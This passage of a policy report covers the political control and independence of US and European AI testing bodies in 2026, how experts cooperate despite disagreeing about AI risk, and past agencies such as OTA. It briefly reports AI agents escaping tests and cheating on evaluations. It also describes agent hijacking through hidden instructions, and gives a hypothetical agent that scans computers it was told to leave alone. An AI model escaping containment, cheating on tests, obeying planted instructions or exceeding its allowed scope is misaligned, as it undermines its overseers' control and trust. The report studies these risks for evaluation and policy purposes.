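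On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), and the Act exempts some research activities. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

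## Can the work survive a change of political direction?

Only the EU's legislators can take away the powers that the AI Act gives the European AI Office. The Commerce Department set up CAISI at President Biden's direction, not under a law of its own, so the next president could change its name, mission and leaders without asking Congress. President Trump's administration has changed all three since January 2025. CAISI's staff have kept testing models, but they publish less than before and had little influence on the biggest decisions about AI in 2026.

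### A new name and mission

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he took office, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. Most of the staff were still on probation that month, so the government could dismiss them more easily than established civil servants. It is unclear how many lost their jobs. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists 73 layoffs, but it is a weak source and the figure seems to cover all of NIST.

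Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST's new instructions to the institute's outside partners had dropped the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness". In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, according to NIST slides from March 2026. The slides still listed the revised framework as future work. A researcher who studies discrimination would probably have concluded that the government no longer wanted that work, while a specialist in chemical weapons could have carried on as before.

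Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that these would no longer limit innovators. But he kept the institute's main job, testing models under voluntary agreements with companies. He also asked it to look for hidden backdoors in foreign AI systems and assess other countries' progress in AI. NIST (2025) confirmed that CAISI would stay within the agency. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for an advocacy group, Chris MacKenzie said the change continued the institute's "core mission under a new name".

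In his statement, Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. This favours people who reason from problems in existing systems over those who reason about much more advanced ones. It needn't exclude the latter, because some of what they worry about has become demonstrable. For example, CAISI has published research on AI agents that cheat on tests, a subject that also interests researchers who fear that people will lose control of AI.

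### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He lost the job within days, and there are two accounts of why.

According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, and that he was asked to resign. Anthropic was in a legal battle with the administration. It had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. Burns's LinkedIn profile showed he had worked at Anthropic since December 2024. If the White House really was surprised, it had probably been told little about the appointment.

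The Commerce Department's account is milder. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, an article for the conservative news site the Daily Signal, reports that officials selected someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. One official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said only that the department wanted to go in a different direction.

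Both accounts could be true, since a director four days into the job is usually still being onboarded. The department also gave no reason for the change, so its account doesn't contradict the Post's. The Daily Signal first reported that Burns would leave CAISI and later corrected this, which suggests that even people close to the decision were unsure whether he had started. Hostility towards Anthropic is the best available explanation, but the evidence for it comes from unnamed sources.

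His replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to CNA, a Singaporean news outlet. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, had spent several weeks reviewing candidates.

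That claim is hard to check. In April the department called Fall the "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, without saying he was an interim. Raman became NIST's director on 30 June, less than three weeks before Fall resigned. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick in August that, according to public reports, the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. The reports support this for Burns, but there is no comparable evidence about Fall.

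Raman became acting director as well as head of NIST. In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still had none on 8 November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

### Who made the decisions in June?

While Fall was director, the government made two decisions that could have given CAISI a central role. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told the Treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to decide how capable a model must be before the process covers it, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

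Companies can voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. But later that month Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which took its Mythos and Fable models offline. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes them as in effect a licensing regime that could extend to other companies.

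Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, but several other people influenced the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been Amazon's point of contact when it raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models. Susie Wiles, then White House chief of staff, helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also mentions David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models a few days before it went offline, and Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and government officials. But Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the outcome.

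Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which supports work on catastrophic AI risks, so the publication may want a stronger CAISI. But there is other evidence that officials overlooked CAISI. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme that coordinates how federal agencies report security flaws. The Commerce Department took part, but CAISI did not appear among the participants, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

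Derek Johnson gives a more favourable account in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. He reported in July that the White House had made CAISI's work one of the main ways of deciding which new models were much more capable than existing ones. Both accounts can be true if officials used CAISI to measure models and then decided among themselves what to do about the results. The British institute has a similar division of labour with officials, but it seems to have more influence. According to Transformer, Anthropic's published safety report on Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's on GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none from CAISI.

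### The move towards the White House

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy on AI. The other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The article does not list Raman or anyone else from CAISI as a member.

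The group had 120 days to assess the risks of AI and recommend how the government should oversee it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Its report would therefore be due around the end of January 2027. On 12 November its members discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). CAISI's mission includes helping industry develop voluntary standards, so the two bodies' work may overlap.

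Some of CAISI's leaders may also have moved. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to transfer three senior officials to the White House, to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job. Transformer estimates that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, so CAISI probably has only a few dozen people, few enough that losing three leaders would affect its work.

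The new reporting line soon became less certain. In November the administration replaced Cairncross. Trump thought he lacked the credentials for the job, according to a person quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Clayton took charge of the cyber office until the Senate could vote on a successor. If the transfer went ahead as planned, the three officials now answer partly to the head of the intelligence community. The Super Intelligence Force was meant to report to Wiles as well as Trump, but Stephen Miller had replaced her as chief of staff by the time Cairncross left. Being close to the White House can give CAISI influence but also exposes it to frequent changes there.

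CAISI's future role also depends on an agreement that six technology companies signed in September, promising to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee overseeing the teams is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked in the Associated Press report what government testing was for if companies were setting up their own evaluators. One answer is that CAISI can consult weapons experts with security clearances, which most private auditors can't do.

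### The technical work that continued

CAISI's research on "agent hijacking" began under Biden and continued under Trump. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will carry them out. To test for this, CAISI built a copy of a Google office suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It published the first experiments in January 2025, the month Trump took office.

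By March 2026 CAISI had added a system that finds attacks automatically by repeatedly varying and selecting them. It measures how much effort an attacker needs to break into each model. This is more informative than testing with a fixed list of attacks, because a model may resist every attack on the list and still fail against an attacker who adapts. CAISI had also received about 400 responses to a request for advice on securing AI agents. In its draft evaluation guidelines, CAISI asks testers to use valid, transparent and reproducible methods, in keeping with NIST's measurement tradition.

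The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 gave CAISI more models to test. CAISI also kept publishing some results after the White House reportedly told it in June to stop. In July, for example, CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna quotes the assessment's finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

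These later assessments cover Chinese models, and even they may omit some of what CAISI used to publish. The AI Action Plan asked CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. Khanna cites a report that CAISI has stopped publishing such findings. Political leaders had added this work themselves, so they may suppress subjects they chose as well as those that matter to their opponents.

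There is less evidence about staff. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites AI experts to apply for federal jobs, visit as guest researchers or collaborate through nonprofits. This shows that CAISI wanted to recruit, but not how many people it hired or kept. Paul Christiano worked there under both presidents, which provided some continuity.

CAISI's official mission has barely changed since June 2025, except that the version on NIST's website now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". So its staff can still point to a written instruction to test models. But the mission does not require the government to publish the results or consider them before it acts.

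### Disagreements among colleagues and orders from above

Officials outside CAISI removed Burns, told the center to stop publishing, decided what to do about Anthropic's models and planned to transfer the center's leaders. No report suggests that any of these decisions began with a dispute between safety researchers and security specialists. Officials could have made the same decisions even if those staff had all agreed about the future of AI, so the decisions don't show that CAISI's staff fell out with each other.

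Unnamed NIST staff allegedly objected to Christiano, whom political leaders had chosen, while political leaders reportedly objected to Burns, whom the Commerce Department had chosen. Both objections concerned the researcher's past associations, not anything he had done in the job. Staff who object to a new colleague can still work with him and may change their minds, but Burns had only four days in the job, too little time for anyone to judge his tests.

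The clearest reported conflict of 2026 was between Cairncross and Bessent. Axios reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not responded urgently enough. The argument was partly about who was in charge, so CAISI's staff could not have settled it with better test results. In research on teams, this kind of conflict is associated with the worst performance, although nobody has measured this in a cabinet.

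Orders from above can still damage relations between colleagues. If leaders appear to reject people because of a former employer, recruits from that company may keep quiet about their views, and their colleagues may see them as a liability. If a few staff report to the White House while the rest remain at NIST, those few may know about decisions that the rest don't know about, much as staff with security clearances do. No public evidence shows that either has happened, but a director could reduce both risks by telling all staff how the White House uses their findings.

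### The case for political control

Elected leaders have good reasons to want control over an AI testing body. Taking two leading models offline for nearly three weeks affected their users, the company and relations with allies. CAISI's testers could say what the models were able to do, but they had no special authority to decide whether the danger justified that disruption. Unlike a NIST scientist, a president who gets that decision wrong can be voted out.

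Control from the centre may also make testing more useful. Some people told the Associated Press that working more closely with Trump could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's institute gained from close ties to the prime minister, which lends this some support. Some of the relevant evidence is also secret, so the NSA has to be involved.

A reasonable objection to Burns was that he would have overseen tests of models from Anthropic, which he had just left and which was fighting the government in court. Officials could have required him to stay out of decisions about Anthropic, but that would have excluded him from much of the most important testing. They did not publicly give this objection as their reason.

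### The case for independence

An independent body can tell political leaders things they do not want to hear. If officials can block a finding because it embarrasses them or a company they favour, outsiders cannot tell whether silence means a model passed. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating AI model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. He argued that this overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

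Demand for openness extends beyond the administration's opponents. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June asking them to let CAISI continue its work and publish as much as possible. He supported giving the NSA a role and wanted the two agencies to work together. He also argued that open findings help other researchers, and pointed out that CAISI had used its reports to warn American businesses about flaws in Chinese models.

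A testing body can publish its results while under political control. The federal agency that crash-tests cars belongs to a cabinet department and publishes its results. The British institute is close to the prime minister and also publishes much of its work. A sensible division would let elected leaders choose which dangers to study and how to respond, while technical staff choose the methods and report the results. By that standard, Lutnick was entitled to rewrite CAISI's mission, even if critics disliked the new one. A general instruction to stop publishing is much harder to defend, because it covers findings that are merely embarrassing as well as recipes for attacks.

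### Possible protections

Representative Jay Obernolte wants to make CAISI permanent by law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June 2026, would do this and raise CAISI's authorised funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. The act would also order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more powers.

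Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a more ambitious bill that would authorise $100 million. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license private organisations to audit AI models. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Most Democrats opposed a provision that would have overridden state AI laws, which left the bill with almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

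A rival proposal by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would make reviews compulsory but assign them to the NSA. Developers would have to hand over advanced models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate each one, which could be extended by another 30, and its recommendations would generally bind the company. Such a law would make government testing much harder to abolish, but it could leave CAISI with less to do.

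The table compares four ways to protect the work.

| Protection | What it could prevent | What it would leave open | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founding law | A president abolishing CAISI or rewriting its duties alone | Dismissing the director or withholding results, unless the law covers them | Proposed |
| A fixed term for the director | A dismissal after a few days | Dismissal for reasons the law allows, or pressure to resign | Not in place |
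| A senior technical deputy | A halt to testing whenever the director leaves | Orders to stop publishing | No formal guarantee, though Christiano provided some continuity |
| A parent agency with its own standing | A gap in management, or a sudden change in scientific methods | Orders from the department or the White House | In place, through NIST |

A fixed term for the director would help only if the law also limited the reasons for dismissal, and courts might not uphold such a limit for an executive branch official. A fixed term could also leave CAISI stuck with a bad director. A technical deputy from the career civil service would be easier to arrange. The deputy could approve test methods and keep a record of disagreements while political leaders argued over who should be in charge. But the deputy would need the staff's respect, and would still have to obey an order to keep a finding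 secret.

NIST has already given CAISI some protection. NIST's director could take over when Fall left, and its tradition of public comment gave outsiders a say in CAISI's guidelines. But NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary reportedly invited White House officials to help manage CAISI. Some lawmakers worry that Commerce's main purpose, promoting economic growth, could conflict with safety. They have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, which has national-security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Another department would have its own priorities, though, and the move could drive away staff who had joined a scientific agency.

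None of these four protections would have stopped the order against publishing. Congress could address this by requiring CAISI to publish a summary of every evaluation by a deadline, with a named official responsible for removing dangerous details. The law could also require officials who want to withhold a whole report to explain their reasons privately to the relevant congressional committees. This would protect secrets while making it harder to withhold a result because it was inconvenient.

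Congress has little time to pass any of these bills before they lapse in January 2027, when a new Congress starts. Democrats will control the new Congress, so they can reintroduce the proposals they prefer and call officials to explain why CAISI stopped publishing.

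## Can people cooperate on a task without agreeing why it matters?

Orders from above can change what CAISI's staff test and publish, but the staff still have to build each test together. A safety researcher and an intelligence officer may both want to know whether an AI agent can break into a computer network, but disagree about why it matters. Scholars of law and of science have described how people cooperate despite such differences. In 2023 a group of forecasters instead tried to work on the disagreement itself.

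### Agreeing for different reasons

In the mid-1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote about "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept the same decision for different reasons. Judges with different theories of justice, for example, can agree on who should win a case without deciding whose theory is right. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein argued that such agreements play a large part in law, democratic debate and many other areas of life. His first lecture opens with a passage by John Stuart Mill, who thought that people with different ultimate standards often agree about secondary ends.

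Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. They wanted people who work on AI's near-term problems to cooperate with people who work on its long-term ones. For instance, someone worried about faulty hiring software and someone worried about loss of control could both support a rule requiring companies to report accidents.

Stix and Maas thought such agreements were most suitable when action is urgent and agreement on theory is a long way off. They called these agreements a "stopgap" and admitted that a critic might not think AI urgent enough to need one. They also warned about vague wording. Almost anyone can accept that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", but two people who sign that sentence may not support any of the same policies.

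Some prominent opponents have since agreed on more specific things. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), one side expects AI to transform the world within a decade, while the other, which includes Sayash Kapoor, expects a gradual change like the spread of electricity. Both want independent auditors to test the most advanced models, governments to build their own technical expertise, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They also agree that current AI should not control critical systems autonomously. Three of the essay's authors had spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none.

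The two sides still interpret evidence differently. Both expect AI systems to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan think this will reveal little about whether AI can do the jobs the benchmarks imitate. Their opponents think some of those benchmarks are important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research. So they could commission the same test and then disagree about what the result means.

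### Boundary objects

Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied a similar problem at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, between 1907 and 1939. The museum relied on its director, university administrators, a wealthy patron, and the amateur collectors and trappers who supplied its specimens. *Boundary Objects*, a short introduction to the case, explains that they all had different concerns. A trapper didn't need a theory of evolution to supply a useful animal, as long as he recorded where and when he had caught it.

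Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary object" for something that several groups can each use in their own way while still recognising it as the same thing. They described four types:

- a repository, such as a museum collection, from which people take what they need
- an ideal type, such as a general description of a species, which leaves out local details
- coincident boundaries, where groups study the same area but record different things in it
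- a standardised form, which makes reports from different people comparable.

They considered standard methods equally important. A specimen was useful to the zoologists only if the collectors had preserved and labelled it in the agreed way.

Star later complained that people had reduced the idea to flexibility. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), she explained that a boundary object also has to fit the way the groups work and the information they need. People must be able to move between a loosely defined shared version and the more precise versions each group makes, so a vague phrase that everyone likes doesn't qualify.

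### One cyber evaluation, three purposes

In a hypothetical example, an institute gives an AI agent 40 attempts to break into a copy of a company's network and reach its customer records. A security official wants to estimate the threat from criminals. A safety researcher wants evidence about how AI systems behave when nobody is supervising them. A standards scientist wants to know whether anyone can measure this kind of ability reliably.

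They can agree on the design without discussing any of this, because each has a reason to want the same features.

| Feature of the test | Security official | Safety researcher | Standards scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy of a real company's network | Resembles a likely target | Contains the agent if it misbehaves | Gives every model the same conditions |
| No human help during an attempt | Estimates what an unskilled criminal could do | Measures what the agent can do alone | Removes a source of variation |
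| Full log of every attempt | Identifies techniques that defenders must block | Records any broken instructions | Lets another laboratory check the scoring |
| Forty attempts | Helps estimate the success of a persistent attacker | Gives rare behaviour a chance to appear | Narrows the margin of error |

They agree on the design without agreeing on the reasons for it, which makes this an incompletely theorized agreement. The test is a boundary object because all three use it for different purposes. The log works like the museum's standardised form. The network has coincident boundaries because all three study the same computers but look for different things. While the team builds and runs the test, a disagreement about the future of AI hardly matters. For example, an engineer who finds a fault in the scoring program helps all three.

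Suppose the agent succeeds in six of 40 attempts, or 15%. The official considers an attacker who tries ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting in at least once is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. The scientist calculates a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29% for the success rate, and adds that one network is poor evidence about others. The researcher reads the logs and finds that the agent twice scanned computers it had been told to leave alone, which matters more to her than the success rate.

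All three readings can be correct, so the team could publish them together. But cooperation is harder when the institute must set a threshold for warning the government. The official wants a warning if an attacker has at least an even chance of succeeding once in ten attempts, which means a success rate of 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or 6.7%, per attempt. The measured rate is more than twice that. The scientist replies that the bottom of the confidence interval is about the same as the official's threshold, and she wants to try several more networks before setting a threshold. The researcher would give a warning after a single serious breach of instructions, even if the agent never reached the records.

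The three disagree again about what to advise on release. The official wants the company to give the model to defenders first, so they can fix their systems. The researcher wants the company to hold it back until someone can explain the scans. The scientist would report the measurements and leave the decision to others. The British and American institutes can avoid part of this argument because they don't license models. They can send a company the result with all three opinions. The European AI Office has less freedom because it may have to decide whether the company has broken the law.

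They may also want different tests next. The official proposes a test on a hospital network with people defending it, the scientist proposes repeating the original test on ten other networks, and the researcher wants to test whether the agent behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching. If the institute can afford only one, the 40 attempts in the shared test won't help them choose, because the results don't show which question matters most.

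Secrecy could also separate their work. If the official combined the log with classified intelligence, all three would still share the original log, but they would no longer be able to move between common and specialised versions, which Star considered essential.

### An experiment in changing minds

Adversarial collaboration requires more of opponents than either of these ideas. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes it as scientists who disagree working together to design decisive tests of their competing claims. A neutral moderator often makes sure that each side describes the other's view fairly and that both agree beforehand which results should change their minds.

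Adversarial collaboration doesn't always change participants' beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars who had tried the method were asked whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One scholar said the project had shown when each side's intuition held.

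The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, had reason to try the method on AI. In 2022 it held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with proven records of accurate prediction, forecast threats to humanity's survival. The specialists were much more pessimistic about AI. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but four months of discussion barely changed either group's views, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

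Some critics thought the participants hadn't engaged seriously enough with each other's arguments. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, including safety researchers. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover.

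The sceptics first read material that made the case for concern. Participants then debated in an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes". A crux was a question whose answer, usually available by 2030, would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. Participants and staff came up with about 250 cruxes. The staff turned 33 of the most promising into questions for quick forecasts, and chose four for about an hour's work each. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

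The table shows each group's median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work, judged by cognitive performance, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
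| AI causes at least one of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small change in the concerned group's estimates may have had little to do with the discussions. Six of its members lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments or the public had begun to take the danger more seriously after GPT-4's release. The study also had no comparison group that followed the news without taking part in the discussions.

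Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason the gap lasted. By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants said they were dissatisfied.

Different predictions about the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

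Part of the reason is mathematical. Someone who now puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%. A strong sceptic must therefore expect most future evidence to leave their estimate low.

The two groups disagreed more about the long term. They differed on how soon AI would far surpass people in every important field, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These differences came from more general beliefs. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that less intelligent species had often gone extinct after a more intelligent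 one arrived.

This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how much a typical government team would change its mind. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the reading and some of the concerned participants. The discussions did not produce the evidence that participants had said would change their minds, because most of the cruxes were about events up to 2030.

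The finding about METR is still encouraging for a testing institute. The sceptics would worry more if someone demonstrated dangerous abilities in practice, and the concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without such abilities, so both had reason to want the tests. But they might disagree about what counts as a demonstration. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, the concerned group could see it as an early sign of AI escaping control, while the sceptics could blame poor security in the test.

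People can also support the same action with different estimates of the risk. By the earlier formula, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% should warn if a missed danger is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. For someone who puts it at 0.12%, a missed danger has to be about 830 times as bad. The two median participants would therefore disagree about whether to warn if both thought a missed danger was 100 times as bad, but both would warn if they thought it was 1,000 times as bad. One sceptic similarly argued that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

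### Have the two sides converged since?

Later results give the sceptics some reason to reconsider. By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* added that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. This weakens the case for trusting their low estimates of the danger, though they could still be right about extinction despite their errors about test scores.

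The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a larger panel of experts and superforecasters. In its first survey, superforecasters most often expected AI to be the "technology of the decade". By 2026 their most common answer was "technology of the century", which was also the experts' most common answer, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

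In May and June 2026, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, supposedly the more sceptical group. Both groups' median estimate was 50% for the chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

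Experts in the same survey estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2100. The median estimate was 10% if AI progresses rapidly by 2030 and 2% if progress is slow. But the institute's published summary doesn't give a separate figure for superforecasters. The 2026 experts were also a different sample from the concerned group of 2023, whom the organisers had chosen for their high estimates. So experts and superforecasters now largely agree about serious but limited harm, but the evidence doesn't show whether they still disagree about extinction.

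Researchers may be able to cooperate on many government tests if they agree only on a limited harm they want to prevent. For example, an institute that wants to prevent the next large cyberattack can get support from people who disagree completely about what the world will be like in 2100.

### What a practical agreement can hide

Critics can object that cooperation without agreement only postpones the argument. In the cyber evaluation, the team might avoid setting a threshold by promising to warn ministers about any "serious capability", a phrase vague enough for everyone to accept. If the company then announced that it would release the model in five days, the three colleagues would discover that they had meant different things, with no time to work it out. Each might also feel that the others had broken a promise, and that distrust would make the conflict more damaging than an open disagreement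 at the start.

Another danger is that whoever pays will choose the tests. If ministers fund cyber defence generously, an institute can run one cyber test after another with everyone's sincere consent. The safety researcher gets some useful logs every time, so she has little reason to object to any single test. But after two years the institute may never have run the test she wanted. Someone who wanted to study discrimination might have even less influence, because a network break-in produces hardly any evidence about it.

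These objections are serious, but a shared worldview isn't a realistic alternative. The sceptics in the 2023 experiment typically spent 80 hours on the question, and their median estimate moved by 0.02 percentage points. An institute that waited for its staff to agree about the long-term future would test nothing. Settling a dispute openly doesn't satisfy everyone either. Rights groups, for example, protested against the list of risks in the EU's Code.

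A better reply is to limit what the practical agreement covers. Before a test begins, each group could write down the result that would make it recommend a warning, and the director could decide in advance what to do if only one group's threshold is met. The groups would then argue about a release earlier and more calmly. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper, separates arguments about AI risk into definitions, facts, causes and moral premises, and the team could do the same. More testing might settle the facts, and someone with authority could then decide the rest.

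An institute needs a separate rule for dividing its testing time, because agreement on individual tests can't protect a subject that never gets tested. With 100 days available, it could give the official, the researcher and the scientist 20 days each to use as they chose, and let the director allocate the other 40. Some of the days the three controlled would go to tests that most colleagues considered a waste. The director would still decide which groups got a share, so someone whose subject the institute had already excluded would gain nothing.

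## How have older government agencies handled disagreement among their experts?

Older American agencies that dealt with new technology, nuclear reactors, foreign weapons and space flight all had to act on questions that divided their experts. Each had a procedure for handling such disagreement. An AI institute that wants its own rules can look at these procedures, all of which failed at least once.

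### Options without recommendations

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly because members felt they depended on experts who worked for the president. For each major study, OTA appointed a panel of experts and people with a stake in the subject, who met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA's *The Assessment Process* says the office sought a wide range of views and did not try to make the panel agree. OTA's own staff wrote the report and took responsibility for it. About 40% of its researchers were temporary recruits, much like the AI experts who now join government for a "tour of duty".

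The Office of Technology Assessment's reports compared policy options without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thought this suited members of Congress, who often wanted the pros and cons of each choice so they could make up their own minds (Congressional Research Service, *The Office of Technology Assessment*). The format also made disagreement easier to manage, because a panel member could accept a report's account of a technology without endorsing any policy.

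A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, approved the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) studies and reviewed the major ones before release. A dispute over President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles, showed the board's limits. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of political bias over a critical study by the physicist Ashton Carter. Experts from the missile-defence office and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, also questioned the study's accuracy.

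The director of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) asked three analysts to review its study of missile defence. They praised it and told him not to withdraw it, but the Heritage Foundation called them unsympathetic to missile defence, so their review did little to persuade the critics. Reviewers chosen by both sides might have been more convincing. Heritage had otherwise praised OTA's independence, and was most concerned about work that OTA's board hadn't requested or reviewed.

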